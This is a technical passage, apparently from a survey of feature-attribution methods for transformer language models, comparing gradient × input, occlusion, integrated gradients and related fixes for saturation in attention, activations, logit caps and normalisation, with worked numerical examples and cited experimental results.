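One prompt in the experiments of Kramár and colleagues is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", with the expected continuation "Jessica". A model can produce this continuation with an attention head that copies a name from earlier in the sentence. The "Jessica" in the prompt then supplies the value, like token A. The second "Michael" contributes nothing to the copied name but indicates which of the two names to copy, like token B.

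### Weights close to zero

The same error occurs when a position's attention weight starts near zero. If the gap is −8, the first position has a weight of 0.0003. A key change that raises the gap to 2 increases z by 4.40, but the gradient again predicts a change of 0.017. In text, this can happen when one word keeps a head's attention away from another. Removing that word lets the head attend to the other, but the removed word's gradient is close to zero.

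The score increase needed for a position with little attention weight to matter depends on the logarithm of that weight. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives the relevant bound in a proof about patching. Raising a position's score raises the log-odds of its weight by the same amount. If the weight is α, raising the score by log(1/α) therefore brings the weight to 1/(2 − α), which is just over one half for small α.

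| Weight α | Score rise, log(1/α) | Actual rise in weight | Rise predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.0069 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.50 | 0.0009 |

When an attention weight α is ten times smaller, its gradient is also about ten times smaller, but the score needs to rise by only another 2.3 for the weight to become large. If removing a token changes the score by much less than log(1/α), the weight stays small and the small gradient correctly indicates that the token has little importance.

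### The route through the values

A strongly attended token still has a substantial gradient, because the derivative of the head's output with respect to the value v_j is the attention weight s_j. When that weight is 0.9997, almost all of the gradient passes back to whatever produced the value. In a saturated head, the gradient misses only the influence that tokens have on where the head attends. The attended token can have some of this influence itself, because its key helps to attract the attention, so gradient × input may give it too low a score but will rarely give it a score of zero.

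Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, help explain why the scores in the three-token example summed to almost the right total. They compare the total gradient × input over a head's inputs with the total over its outputs. The two totals differ by twice the attention-weighted covariance between the scores and the values, multiplied by the gradient at the output. They prove this for centred scores and inputs, but the softmax derivative above gives the same result without centring. When one position has nearly all the attention, the covariance is close to zero, so the totals nearly agree. Conservation, their name for completeness applied layer by layer, therefore holds almost perfectly in the same heads where the steering tokens have disappeared from the explanation.

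Their remedy for heads that break conservation is to treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, so that all attribution flows through the values. *Playing the network backward* (2026) adopts the same rule for a vision transformer and describes the result as an explanation conditional on the attention pattern that occurred. Such an explanation is reasonable, but it does not measure the effect of removing a token. In the three-token example, the rule lowers B's score from 0.017 to zero. Edin and colleagues object that the rule may discard crucial information.

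How much it discards varies with the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* measures this in six models of up to about a billion parameters. The experiment patched the whole internal state at one position, then repeated the patch with every later attention weight held at its original value. Holding the weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect, summed over 18,221 locations. The tasks were mostly about grammar, sentiment and facts, and their sentence pairs often differed by only a word or two. On such inputs, most influence travels through values, so attention saturation can hide only a small part of the total. The loss could still be large for a particular word. A prompt like the one about Michael and Jessica, where the choice between two names decides the answer, can easily go unnoticed in a sum over tasks.

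### Misranked keys and queries in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching. Their study gives the most direct evidence that saturated attention makes gradient estimates inaccurate in real language models. They used open Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, they took a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and patched in activations from a prompt about Beijing. They measured the true effect of replacing each query, key, value and head output at each position, and plotted its rank against the rank that attribution patching assigned.

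The plot for Pythia-12B contains many pronounced false negatives, which are components with a large true effect but a low estimated rank. They are especially common among keys and queries. Many are keys and queries whose replacement strongly changed an attention weight, as one would expect if the softmax was saturated on the original prompt. The plot compares ranks, so it shows disagreement about the order of the components' effects but not about their size.

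The correction that they propose provides a stronger test of the cause. For each replaced query or key, it recomputes the attention softmax exactly and multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights:

estimate = Σ_j (s_j after the replacement − s_j before) · ∂M/∂s_j

M is again the target score as a function of the model's activations. The correction still approximates everything after the softmax linearly. In the two-position example it gives exactly 4.40, since z is linear in the weights. In Pythia-12B it removed many of the false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement from the full method, AtP*. The correction changes only the treatment of the softmax, so the components it moved up must have ranked too low because of the linear approximation to the softmax.

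The correction also takes little compute, less than two forward passes of the model for all queries and keys. For queries, it combines the queries from one prompt with the keys from the other, which takes about as much compute as normal attention. For keys, it relies on the fact that replacing one key changes only one score in each softmax. The other weights keep their proportions to one another, and the log-odds of the affected weight shift by the change in its score. Updating the weights this way takes time proportional to the square of the prompt length, whereas recomputing the weights at every position for each replaced key would take time proportional to the cube.

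Edin and colleagues change the gradient instead of recomputing the weights. On the backward pass, they divide the scores by a constant above 1, the temperature, before applying the softmax, which makes the weights less extreme. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives a version with a temperature of 2. In the two-position example, this version raises the predicted drop from 0.017 to 0.44, still only a tenth of the true value. It also halves the gradient of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions, where the ordinary gradient is exact for small changes. Edin and colleagues chose their method empirically to approximate the removal of several attention scores at once, so there is no reason to expect it to match the effect of removing one.

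*Matryoshka attribution* also cites a claim that easily saturated attention gradients are a major reason why gradient attribution fails in language models. The Pythia results support this for queries and keys but do not establish it for input tokens, whose influence also travels through the values. The success of a correction does not always show which flat function was responsible. *EAP-GP* (2025) argues that saturation causes wrong scores on the connections between components, and reports more faithful results from a gradient averaged along an adaptive path. Such an average samples all the nonlinear functions along the way, so the improvement could come from any of them.

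The evidence from Pythia is limited. Kramár and colleagues tested one family of models on a small set of prompts, often a single pair. They measured how well the method ranked components, not how accurate the estimated sizes were. They also did not count false positives, which the softmax can produce too. For example, if the gap in the two-position head goes from 0 to −10, the gradient predicts a drop of 12.5, but z falls by only 2.5, because the softmax is steep where the change starts and flat where it ends.

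### Near-zero scores from cancellation

Cancellation between routes can also hide an important component, even when every function along them is steep. Suppose a neuron raises the target score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a net effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated net effect is 0.1, and the neuron looks unimportant although its gradient along each route is large.

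Kramár and colleagues use a procedure called GradDrop to expose such cases. It runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient paths through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If one side of a cancellation passes through the blocked layer, the other side shows up in the estimate. On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had most seriously missed.

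To check three of these neurons for cancellation, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratio was 5.35 for one and 12.2 for another, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. A direct effect 12 times the total requires an indirect effect that nearly offsets it. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains its low rank, the effects of two indirect routes must have cancelled. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because cancellation usually depends on the particular prompt.

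An input token has even more routes to the output than a neuron, so opposing effects along those routes can also nearly cancel in its gradient score. A near-zero gradient and a large occlusion score are therefore not enough to diagnose saturation. Recomputing the softmax would correct for a saturated attention weight but not for this cancellation.

### Activation functions are flat on one side

Between attention steps, each position passes through a block of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called u, and applies an activation function to it. An attention weight levels off at both 0 and 1, but ReLU, the simplest activation function, is flat only where u is negative. The neuron is inactive there and passes back no gradient, so gradient × input misses the effect that tokens have by keeping the neuron inactive.

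In this example, a neuron has u = 1 − 3x, where x is 1 if a certain token is present and 0 if it is absent. The token lowers u from 1 to −2, which makes the neuron inactive. The table also includes GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU that are common in language models. GELU is u · Φ(u), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and SiLU is u · σ(u).

| Activation | Output with token | Output without token | Occlusion | Gradient × input |
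|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| GELU | −0.05 | 0.84 | −0.89 | 0.26 |
| SiLU | −0.24 | 0.73 | −0.97 | 0.27 |

For GELU and SiLU, the gradient can even have the wrong sign. Both functions dip slightly below zero before they flatten out, and to the left of the dip they slope downwards. Weakening the token slightly would lower the neuron's output a little, whereas removing it would raise the output a lot.

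The opposite error occurs in active neurons. If u = −2 + 3x, the token (x = 1) switches the neuron on. With ReLU, removing the token (x = 0) lowers the output by 1, but gradient × input assigns it 3. The slope is 3 for only the first third of the way to the baseline, and zero after that. So gradients tend to understate tokens that keep a neuron off and overstate tokens that keep it on, and either error can change which of two tokens ranks higher.

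Sarpong and Commey use an inactive ReLU as their standard example of saturation and warn that, on long inputs, the accumulated effect gives important features a score of zero. A single inactive neuron cannot do this in a transformer, because every token acts through thousands of neurons and residual connections carry each position's vector past every block unchanged. A token's gradient is the sum over all these routes, so a flat neuron removes only its own contribution. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish saturation from gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients vary rapidly from one input to the next. A shattered gradient can be large and still be a poor predictor of how the output changes when a token is removed.

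Many recent models use gated units, which apply an activation function to one weighted sum and multiply the result, called the gate, by a second weighted sum. When the gate is closed, meaning close to zero, the gradient to the second sum is also close to zero. A closed gate therefore hides from the gradient both the tokens that keep it closed and those that would contribute through the second sum. When the gate is open, gradients reach both sums.

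When the gate is open, however, the product causes gradient × input to double count, an error that comes from curvature rather than flatness. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with the product of a query and a key that both depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the two weights are 4 and 5, the product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but gradient × input gives 360 because it counts the effect through each factor separately. Edin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the gradient by two at each multiplication. Without the correction, a token whose effect passes through a product can outrank a token whose effect is equal but does not pass through one.

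Holding the gate constant also preserves totals without undoing saturation. *Playing the network backward* does this for GELU, keeping Φ(u) fixed while differentiating u · Φ(u). For the inactive neuron in the table, the token's score becomes −0.07, which now has the right sign but is only about a thirteenth of the true effect, −0.89. A fix modelled on the softmax correction works better. To find one component's effect on a neuron, Kramár and colleagues suggest estimating the change in u linearly and then recomputing the activation function exactly. In this example, that would give the full effect, although errors can still arise in later layers.

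### Soft-capped logits

Some models limit the size of their logits by passing each raw logit o through κ tanh(o/κ). This soft cap is nearly linear for small logits and levels off at κ and −κ. Gemma-2, an open model from Google, uses it with κ = 30. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that, halfway between the original and the patched state, the raw logits of the two answers under comparison had a typical size of 1.4κ, or about 42. At that size, the slope of the cap is only 0.22.

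In an explanation of a single logit, the cap's slope scales every token's score equally, so the order of the tokens doesn't change. A logit difference involves two slopes, so the order can change. If the target's raw logit is 42 and its rival's is 20, the slopes are 0.22 and 0.66. A token that acts on the rival then gets about three times the score of a token that changes the target's raw logit by the same amount. Logit differences are attractive because a shift common to all raw logits cancels out, but the cap prevents this by compressing some logits more than others before the softmax.

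The same work measured the effect by switching the cap off in Gemma-2-9B while leaving the weights and hidden states unchanged. For each task, it computed a first-order prediction of the largest effect that patching any one direction of the final state could have. With the cap on, the actual maximum was typically 1.26 times the prediction and significantly exceeded it in 47 of 71 tasks, compared with none when the cap was off. In the 13 other models, which have no cap on their final logits, the ratio was between 0.96 and 1.00. An error of about a quarter is small compared with the factor of 260 in the attention example, but the predictions used midpoint gradients, which are more accurate than gradients at the actual input.

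### Normalisation

Transformers also rescale their internal vectors repeatedly. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, and RMSNorm divides by their root mean square without subtracting the mean. In both cases, doubling the input vector leaves the output the same. If f(x) is the target score as a function of the vector x that enters the normalisation, then f(cx) = f(x) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives

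x · ∇f(x) = 0

This is gradient × input for the whole vector with a zero baseline. However much information the vector carries, its total score is zero.

In practice, software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the total gradient × input is not exactly zero. Ali and colleagues show that LayerNorm multiplies this total by ε/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the vector's entries. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a variance of 1, LayerNorm shrinks the total to a hundred-thousandth of its size. They call this a relevance collapse and find that it breaks conservation especially severely.

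Whether the collapse reaches the input tokens depends on the architecture. BERT, an older model for classifying and encoding text, adds up each token's word, position and segment embeddings and normalises the sum before the first attention step. Gradient × input on that sum is therefore almost exactly zero for every token, so ranking tokens by it would only rank tiny remainders. Most current language models normalise only the copy of the vector that each block uses, while the original continues along the residual connection. Scaling an embedding then changes its size relative to what later blocks add, so its total score need not be zero. The total is still almost exactly zero for the vector that enters the final normalisation.

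Individual contributions to the vector can have nonzero scores even when the total is zero, as long as the positive and negative scores cancel. This cancellation distorts the ranking most when one contribution dominates. Suppose that token 1 contributes (10, 0) to a vector and token 2 contributes (0, 1). The normalisation divides the sum, (10, 1), by its length, and the target is the first entry of the result.

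| Contribution | Occlusion | Gradient × input | Gradient × input with the length held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| Token 2 | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0 |

Token 1 is responsible for nearly the whole output, but its gradient × input score is no larger in absolute value than token 2's. Any token with an effect of 0.1 through another route would rank above it. The gradient is small because slightly scaling token 1's contribution hardly changes the vector's direction, even though removing the contribution changes it almost completely.

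The usual remedy, shown in the last column, is to treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. Ali and colleagues proposed this for LayerNorm, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that a similar rule applies to RMSNorm. With the divisor fixed, the normalisation is linear, so ordinary gradient × input conserves the total.

Fixing the divisor can also make attribution less accurate. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. Holding the length fixed reduced the error when the replacement vector had the same length as the original, and nearly always did so when the replacement pointed more than 60 degrees away. For replacements close to the original, it usually increased the error, because the ordinary gradient correctly includes the small change in length. They expect fixing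 the divisor to be unhelpful for single neurons and attention heads, which each contribute little to the vector, and more useful for replacing the whole vector at a position, but they did not test this in a language model.

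## How occlusion responds to a saturated prediction

Even when the model's output is flat around the actual input, occlusion can measure a token's effect if removing the token moves the input outside the flat region. Whether it does depends on how much the removal changes the input and how far the region extends.

For an output probability, log-odds measure both distances. Suppose a model gives its prediction a probability of 0.9975, which is a log-odds of 6. The table shows the scores of a token that adds 2, 6 or 12 to the log-odds.

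| Token's contribution to the log-odds | Probability after removal | Occlusion | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.030 |

Removing the token that contributes 12 takes the log-odds from 6 to −6, across the steep part of the sigmoid, so the occlusion score shows the token's full effect. Removing the token that contributes 2 leaves the log-odds on the plateau, and its occlusion score is only about three times its gradient score.

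### Two tokens that are each sufficient

Extra evidence for the same prediction widens the plateau. Take

f = σ(12x₁ + 12x₂ − 6)

at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The log-odds are 18 with both tokens, 6 with either one and −6 with neither. The gradient for each token is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Removing either token lowers the probability by 0.0025, and removing both lowers it by 0.9975. Integrated gradients gives each token about 0.5.

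Gradient × input and occlusion now both give each token a low score, and both miss the tokens' joint importance. If a third token adds 0.05x₃ to f, both methods wrongly rank it first, although the other two tokens together change f by 20 times as much. Close agreement between a gradient score and an occlusion score is therefore no evidence that the prediction is unsaturated.

The occlusion scores correctly measure the effect of deleting each word on its own, and neither deletion changes the prediction much. But two small scores do not imply that deleting both words would have a small effect.

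### Additive evidence and either-or

Changing the scale helps with some redundant tokens and not with others. In the example above, each token adds its own 12 to the log-odds, and the tokens look redundant only because the probability has levelled off. Compare a model whose log-odds are

12(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) − 6

Here the first token added contributes 12 and the second contributes nothing. A prompt that states the same fact twice could produce this pattern if the model can copy the answer from either place.

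| Score | Additive, probability | Additive, log-odds | Either-or, probability | Either-or, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, each token | 0.0000002 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, each token | 0.0025 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Both tokens removed | 0.9975 | 24 | 0.995 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, each token | 0.499 | 12 | 0.498 | 6 |

Log-odds recover each token's contribution in the additive model, but in the either-or model, removing one token leaves the target score unchanged. The scores before and after removal stay equal under any rescaling, so the occlusion score is zero on every scale. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Judea Pearl's work on causation, in which two soldiers fire at a prisoner and either shot would kill him. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner, so neither soldier seems responsible for his death.

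An analyst can distinguish the two patterns with one more run of the model, by removing both tokens together and comparing the fall in log-odds with the sum of the falls from removing each one separately. In the additive model, both figures are 24. In the either-or model, the joint fall is 12 and the separate falls sum to zero.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call features redundant when their combined influence is less than the sum of their separate influences. This definition can seem reversed here because it describes adding features to a context, whereas occlusion removes them. In the either-or model, adding either token to the baseline raises the log-odds by 12, and adding both also raises them by 12, which is less than the sum of 24.

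*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies leave-one-out to teams of language-model agents in which every agent has an identical copy. The scores collapse because when one agent is removed, its copy still does the work. In one case with redundancy, a reference attribution gave three agents scores of 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. The same arithmetic applies to occluding duplicate tokens.

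### When the target score is a rounded number

Occlusion can also leave the predicted score unchanged for most words in an ordinary sentence. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to judge 100 sentences from film reviews, averaging 18 words each. They had no access to token probabilities, so they used a score between 0 and 1 that the model wrote in its answer. Deleting a single word left this score unchanged for 82.6% of words when the model explained its judgement before giving it, and for 54.5% when it gave the judgement first.

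Such a plateau can extend across several successive word deletions. ChatGPT gave "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" a score of 0.90. Removing "ever" left the score unchanged, and then removing "greatest" lowered it to 0.80. The score stayed at 0.80 when "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" were also removed, and fell to 0.50 only when "One" was removed.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the model fills in missing words and treats the gaps as typing errors, as a human reader would. Rounding is another cause, because the model tends to write figures such as 0.8 and 0.9, which hide small changes in whatever determines the figure. Switching to log-odds cannot recover these changes, since the written number is the same before and after. When only a rounded score is available, pieces of evidence that add together can therefore look as if either alone were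 enough. The experiment cannot separate the effect of rounding from the model's tolerance of missing words. Doing so would require token probabilities.

### Attention self-repair

The softmax in an attention head can make either of two positions sufficient for the same output. Edin and colleagues give an example with three positions, with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If an intervention removes the first position's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. The same happens if the intervention removes only the second score. The output changes to 0 only if both scores are removed, which shifts attention to the third position.

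A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so let the three scores be 10, 10 and 0, and let removal set a score to −10. The output is the share of attention on the first two positions, and its log-odds are

log(exp(a₁) + exp(a₂)) − a₃

The first term is a smooth approximation to the larger of the two scores. Removing one score lowers the log-odds from 10.7 to 10.0, and removing both lowers them to −9.3. So even in log-odds, either score alone has nearly the same effect as both together.

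The gradient vanishes because any weight that one position gains comes from another that contributes the same thing to the output. Edin and colleagues turn this into a proposition. Call a position significant if its weight exceeds a threshold ε, and assume that g, the effect of a position's weight on the output, is the same at all significant positions. Then for every significant position j,

|∂z/∂a_j| ≤ ε s_j Σ |g_j − g_k|

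where the sum runs over the positions that are not significant. The proof starts from the formula for the score gradient, s_j Σ_k s_k(g_j − g_k). Terms for other significant positions are zero by assumption, and each remaining term has a weight s_k of at most ε. With the scores 10, 10 and 0, the gradient is about 0.00001 for each of the first two scores.

The bound is tight in a head with three positions but can be loose in a long prompt. For example, sixty positions with a weight of 0.005 each all fall below a significance threshold of 0.01, but together they hold 30% of the attention. The gradient in such a head is not necessarily small, even when the significant positions are perfectly redundant.

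Self-repair hides the effect of occluding a single attention score, but it may not hide the effect of occluding an input token. A token that shapes the query affects every score in the head. If removing such a token lowers both scores from 10 to −10, the head's output falls from 1 to almost 0. Occlusion measures this full drop, while gradient × input predicts a drop of 0.0005. Self-repair then produces an ordinary disagreement between the two methods. If the token affects only one of the two scores, both methods assign it almost no attribution.

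#### How common it is

To look for self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues searched for heads that fit their assumption. They kept sets of attention weights that included at least one weight in the top 1% by importance and at least two weights above 0.01. They also required g to vary little across the significant positions in each set, with a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean. They then removed the two largest scores, separately and together.

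Removing both scores together consistently changed the output by more than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The finding held under stricter and looser thresholds.

These counts show that self-repair happens in all of these models, but they give little evidence of how much it matters. Even a small language model has hundreds of heads, and each computes a new set of weights at every position, so a few hundred cases are a small fraction of the total. The search also selected the heads where the theory predicts redundancy, and it did not measure what share of a prediction's total attribution that redundancy hides.

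#### A backward pass with softer attention

Edin and colleagues propose raising the softmax temperature on the backward pass as a remedy, which gives some weight to positions that had almost none. These positions are unlikely to have the same g as the redundant ones, so the differences g_j − g_k no longer cancel. With the scores 10, 10 and 0 and a temperature of 2, the predicted effect of lowering both high scores to −10 rises from 0.0005 to about 0.03. The true effect is almost 1, so the estimate is still far too small, but a 70-fold increase can easily change a ranking.

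They combine this step with two others, holding the normalisation divisor fixed and halving the gradient at each multiplication, and call the combination Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). One of their tests used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in which a method has to find the circuit, or set of connections between components, that produces a behaviour. The test keeps a growing share of the highest-ranked connections, replaces the activations on the rest, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching on connections, 1.56 for its best variant with integrated gradients, and 0.27 for a random ranking.

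A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because it leaves out connections that work against that answer. A second measure scores a circuit by how far its behaviour is from the full model's, so exceeding the full model doesn't improve the score. On that measure, GIM and the variant with integrated gradients both scored 0.07, and ordinary attribution patching scored 0.08. GIM's advantage may therefore lie mainly in distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones, as Edin and colleagues suggest.

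The benchmark also contains a few results for exact patching of one connection at a time, which is occlusion inside the model. On GPT-2 it slightly beat GIM, a gradient estimate (2.30 against 2.24), but on Qwen-2.5 it did worse than GIM on both the same task (1.21 against 2.02) and multiple-choice questions (0.85 against 2.47). The benchmark removes many connections together, so measuring them one at a time can miss their combined effect.

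Edin and colleagues compared GIM with other gradient methods for input tokens on seven models and six datasets, using the embedding of a whitespace token as the baseline. They removed tokens cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the fall in output as a fraction of the original. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, the average fall for Llama-3.2 1B was 0.69 when GIM ranked the tokens, 0.20 when IG did and 0.18 when gradient × input did. But for Qwen-2.5 3B on the sentiment of Twitter posts, gradient × input reached 0.73 and GIM 0.72. AttnLRP, an earlier method from which GIM takes the halving step, came close to GIM throughout and sometimes beat it.

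Little of this gain came from the correction for self-repair. Edin and colleagues reran the token experiments on five of the models, leaving out one step at a time. The following table averages their results over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The second column shows the results of removing the lowest-ranked tokens first, so smaller values are better.

| Version of GIM | Output lost, highest-ranked first | Output lost, lowest-ranked first |
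|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softer attention | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the fixed divisor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Adding only the softer attention to plain gradients had mixed results. On BoolQ, it raised the score of Llama-3.2 1B from 0.18 to 0.35 and lowered that of Llama-3.2 3B from 0.45 to 0.25. Self-repair does occur, but in these tests it hindered token ranking much less than normalisation and double counting did. The experiments also left out token occlusion, which Edin and colleagues considered too computationally demanding, so they cannot show whether GIM brings gradients closer to occlusion.

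Edin and colleagues argue that an estimate should target the joint effect if the change under study would alter several interacting scores, and the individual effect otherwise. When the change is early in the network, it is hard to trace which later scores it alters, and their method assumes that it alters all of them.

### Removing tokens together

The direct way to find redundant tokens is to remove them together. Testing every pair takes 4,950 runs for a prompt of 100 tokens and 499,500 for one of 1,000 tokens. Testing pairs is not enough if the same fact appears three times in the prompt. A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible subsets, so practical methods test a sample of them.

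Many perturbation methods estimate the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is a token's average contribution over every possible order of adding the tokens to the baseline one at a time. In the either-or model, whichever token comes first adds 12 to the log-odds and the other adds nothing, so each gets 6. For σ(12x₁ + 12x₂ − 6), each token gets 0.499, the same as with integrated gradients.

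Shapley values and occlusion scores are more informative together than either is alone. Shapley values show that redundant tokens matter, but not that they are redundant, since each token would also get a Shapley value of 6 if the log-odds were 6x₁ + 6x₂. Occlusion scores distinguish the two models because they are 6 in that additive model and 0 in the either-or model.

LIME, an older method, deletes random subsets of words and fits a linear regression to the results. If every token has an even chance of removal, token 1 of the either-or model affects the output only in the half of the runs that lack token 2, and an unweighted regression gives it a coefficient of 6. The coefficient shrinks as the prompt repeats a fact more often, so the individual tokens of an often-repeated fact can look unimportant. With five copies, the other four are all missing from only one run in 16, so each copy gets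 0.75, compared with a Shapley value of 2.4.

The compute required depends on how many pieces the input has. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) attributes an answer to retrieved documents using about ten subsets per document as a rule of thumb, which means 60 runs for six documents. Huang and colleagues needed an average of 183 runs and about 20 minutes per explanation for LIME on single sentences, whereas occlusion needs one run per word. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), on choosing which passages to keep in a prompt, finds that leave-one-out is a reasonable choice when compute is limited but is less accurate and less robust than Shapley values.

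Some methods avoid most of the runs by changing what they measure. *MaxShapley* (2025) rates how well each source supports each key point of an answer, then calculates exact Shapley values from those ratings. It matches the human annotations as well as KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, with less than 7% of the computation. But its values measure how well the sources support the answer, which can differ from how the model would respond without them. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates every leave-one-out value with a randomised algorithm and computes only a few exactly. This reduces the computation occlusion needs, but when either of two sources is enough to produce the prediction, even a perfect estimate would give both a score of zero.

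Another approach is to report the interaction itself. The log-odds of the either-or model are 12x₁ + 12x₂ − 12x₁x₂ − 6, where the product term represents the redundancy. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) estimates such terms from runs with masked inputs. In its example sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word a single score mark "never" and "fails" as positive, while SPEX identifies the double negative.

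Earlier interaction methods list every combination up to a chosen size and become impractical beyond about 20 features. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few interactions matter and handles about 1,000 features, but it needs roughly 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100. Butler and colleagues cut this to about 2,000 runs by fitting a set of decision trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs and reading the interactions off the trees. This works because large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same features. Across four datasets, their method predicted the model's response to new masks about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit did. Two thousand runs is practical for explaining one puzzling prediction, but not every prediction a model makes.

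### Unnatural inputs

A large occlusion score can have a cause other than an escape from a flat region. Deleting or masking a word creates text unlike the training data, and the model may respond to the oddity instead of the missing information. Removing several words together makes the text even more unusual. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to judge a sentence with missing words until the prompt said that the sentence need not make sense.

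Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use RoBERTa, a text model originally trained to fill in masked words, to demonstrate the problem. They fine-tuned it on classification tasks in the usual way and then masked every token. The model could then use only the length of the text, so it should have done at least as well as always picking the most common class, but it did worse. Even a model originally trained on masked text can therefore respond erratically to masks after fine-tuning.

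One way to keep masked inputs within the training distribution is to include masking in the fine-tuning. Half of each training batch stays intact, and each example in the other half has a random share of its tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. Across 16 datasets, accuracy on ordinary text did not fall, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. Accuracy on fully masked text rose to the level achieved by always guessing the most common class. In a statistical test on the model's internal vectors, masked inputs were consistently compatible with the training distribution only after this fine-tuning.

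With such a model, Madsen and colleagues could compare attribution methods without the objection that masked inputs are unnatural. They masked the top-ranked tokens, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until every token was masked. The table shows the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for masking by the method's ranking, as a percentage of the area for an ideal unsigned ranking. Methods with signed scores can exceed 100%, because masking by their rankings can push the model towards the wrong answer. The tasks are film-review sentiment (SST2) and questions about short synthetic stories (bAbI-2).

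| Method | SST2, signed | SST2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 171.3 | 54.9 | 136.0 | 96.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 105.6 | 45.3 | 136.3 | 98.3 |
| Gradient × input | −12.2 | 23.5 | 65.7 | 92.0 |

On the film reviews, signed gradient × input did worse than a random ranking, and occlusion did far better. This model's fine-tuning included masked text throughout, so unnatural inputs are unlikely to explain the gap. Saturation could explain it, but the experiment did not test for it. On the stories, occlusion and IG were practically equal, so occlusion's advantage depends on the task. The test also measures success by masking tokens, which favours occlusion because it masks tokens too.

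Madsen and colleagues also tried a beam search, which looks for the masking order that lowers accuracy fastest and so can partly account for redundancy. It scored 187.3 on the film reviews and 139.2 on the stories, only slightly more than occlusion. The gain could be small even if redundancy was common, because occlusion's scores were recomputed after every round of masking. Once one of two redundant words was masked, the other's score could rise.

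Masked fine-tuning produces a different model, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain an existing one. It may also increase redundancy, because training a model on texts that often have only a few words visible encourages it to learn every clue to the answer, so that no single clue is indispensable. Madsen and colleagues tested only fill-in-the-blank models. For models that generate text from left to right, they suggest adding a mask token during further training or stating in the prompt that some of the text is redacted, but they leave both to later work.

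## How integrated gradients responds to a saturated prediction

Integrated gradients (IG) averages a token's gradient along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so it picks up a change that happens earlier on the path even when the output is flat around the input. In the earlier example σ(12x₁ − 6) + 0.2x₂, token 1 has a gradient of only 0.030 at the input. At α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, its gradient is 0.31, 2.13, 2.13, 0.31 and 0.03. These five values average 0.984, close to the exact IG score of 0.995.

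### When the sum misses the steep part

Five points are enough in that example because the slope is wide, but a steeper transition can fall between two of the points. Suppose the target score along the path is

f(α) = σ(200(α − 0.15))

The model's output rises from almost 0 to almost 1, and 96% of the rise happens between α = 0.13 and α = 0.17. For a single token with a displacement of 1, the exact IG score is 1. A right-hand sum divides the path into equal steps and uses the gradient at the end of each step.

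| Steps | Computed score | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | −0.998 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

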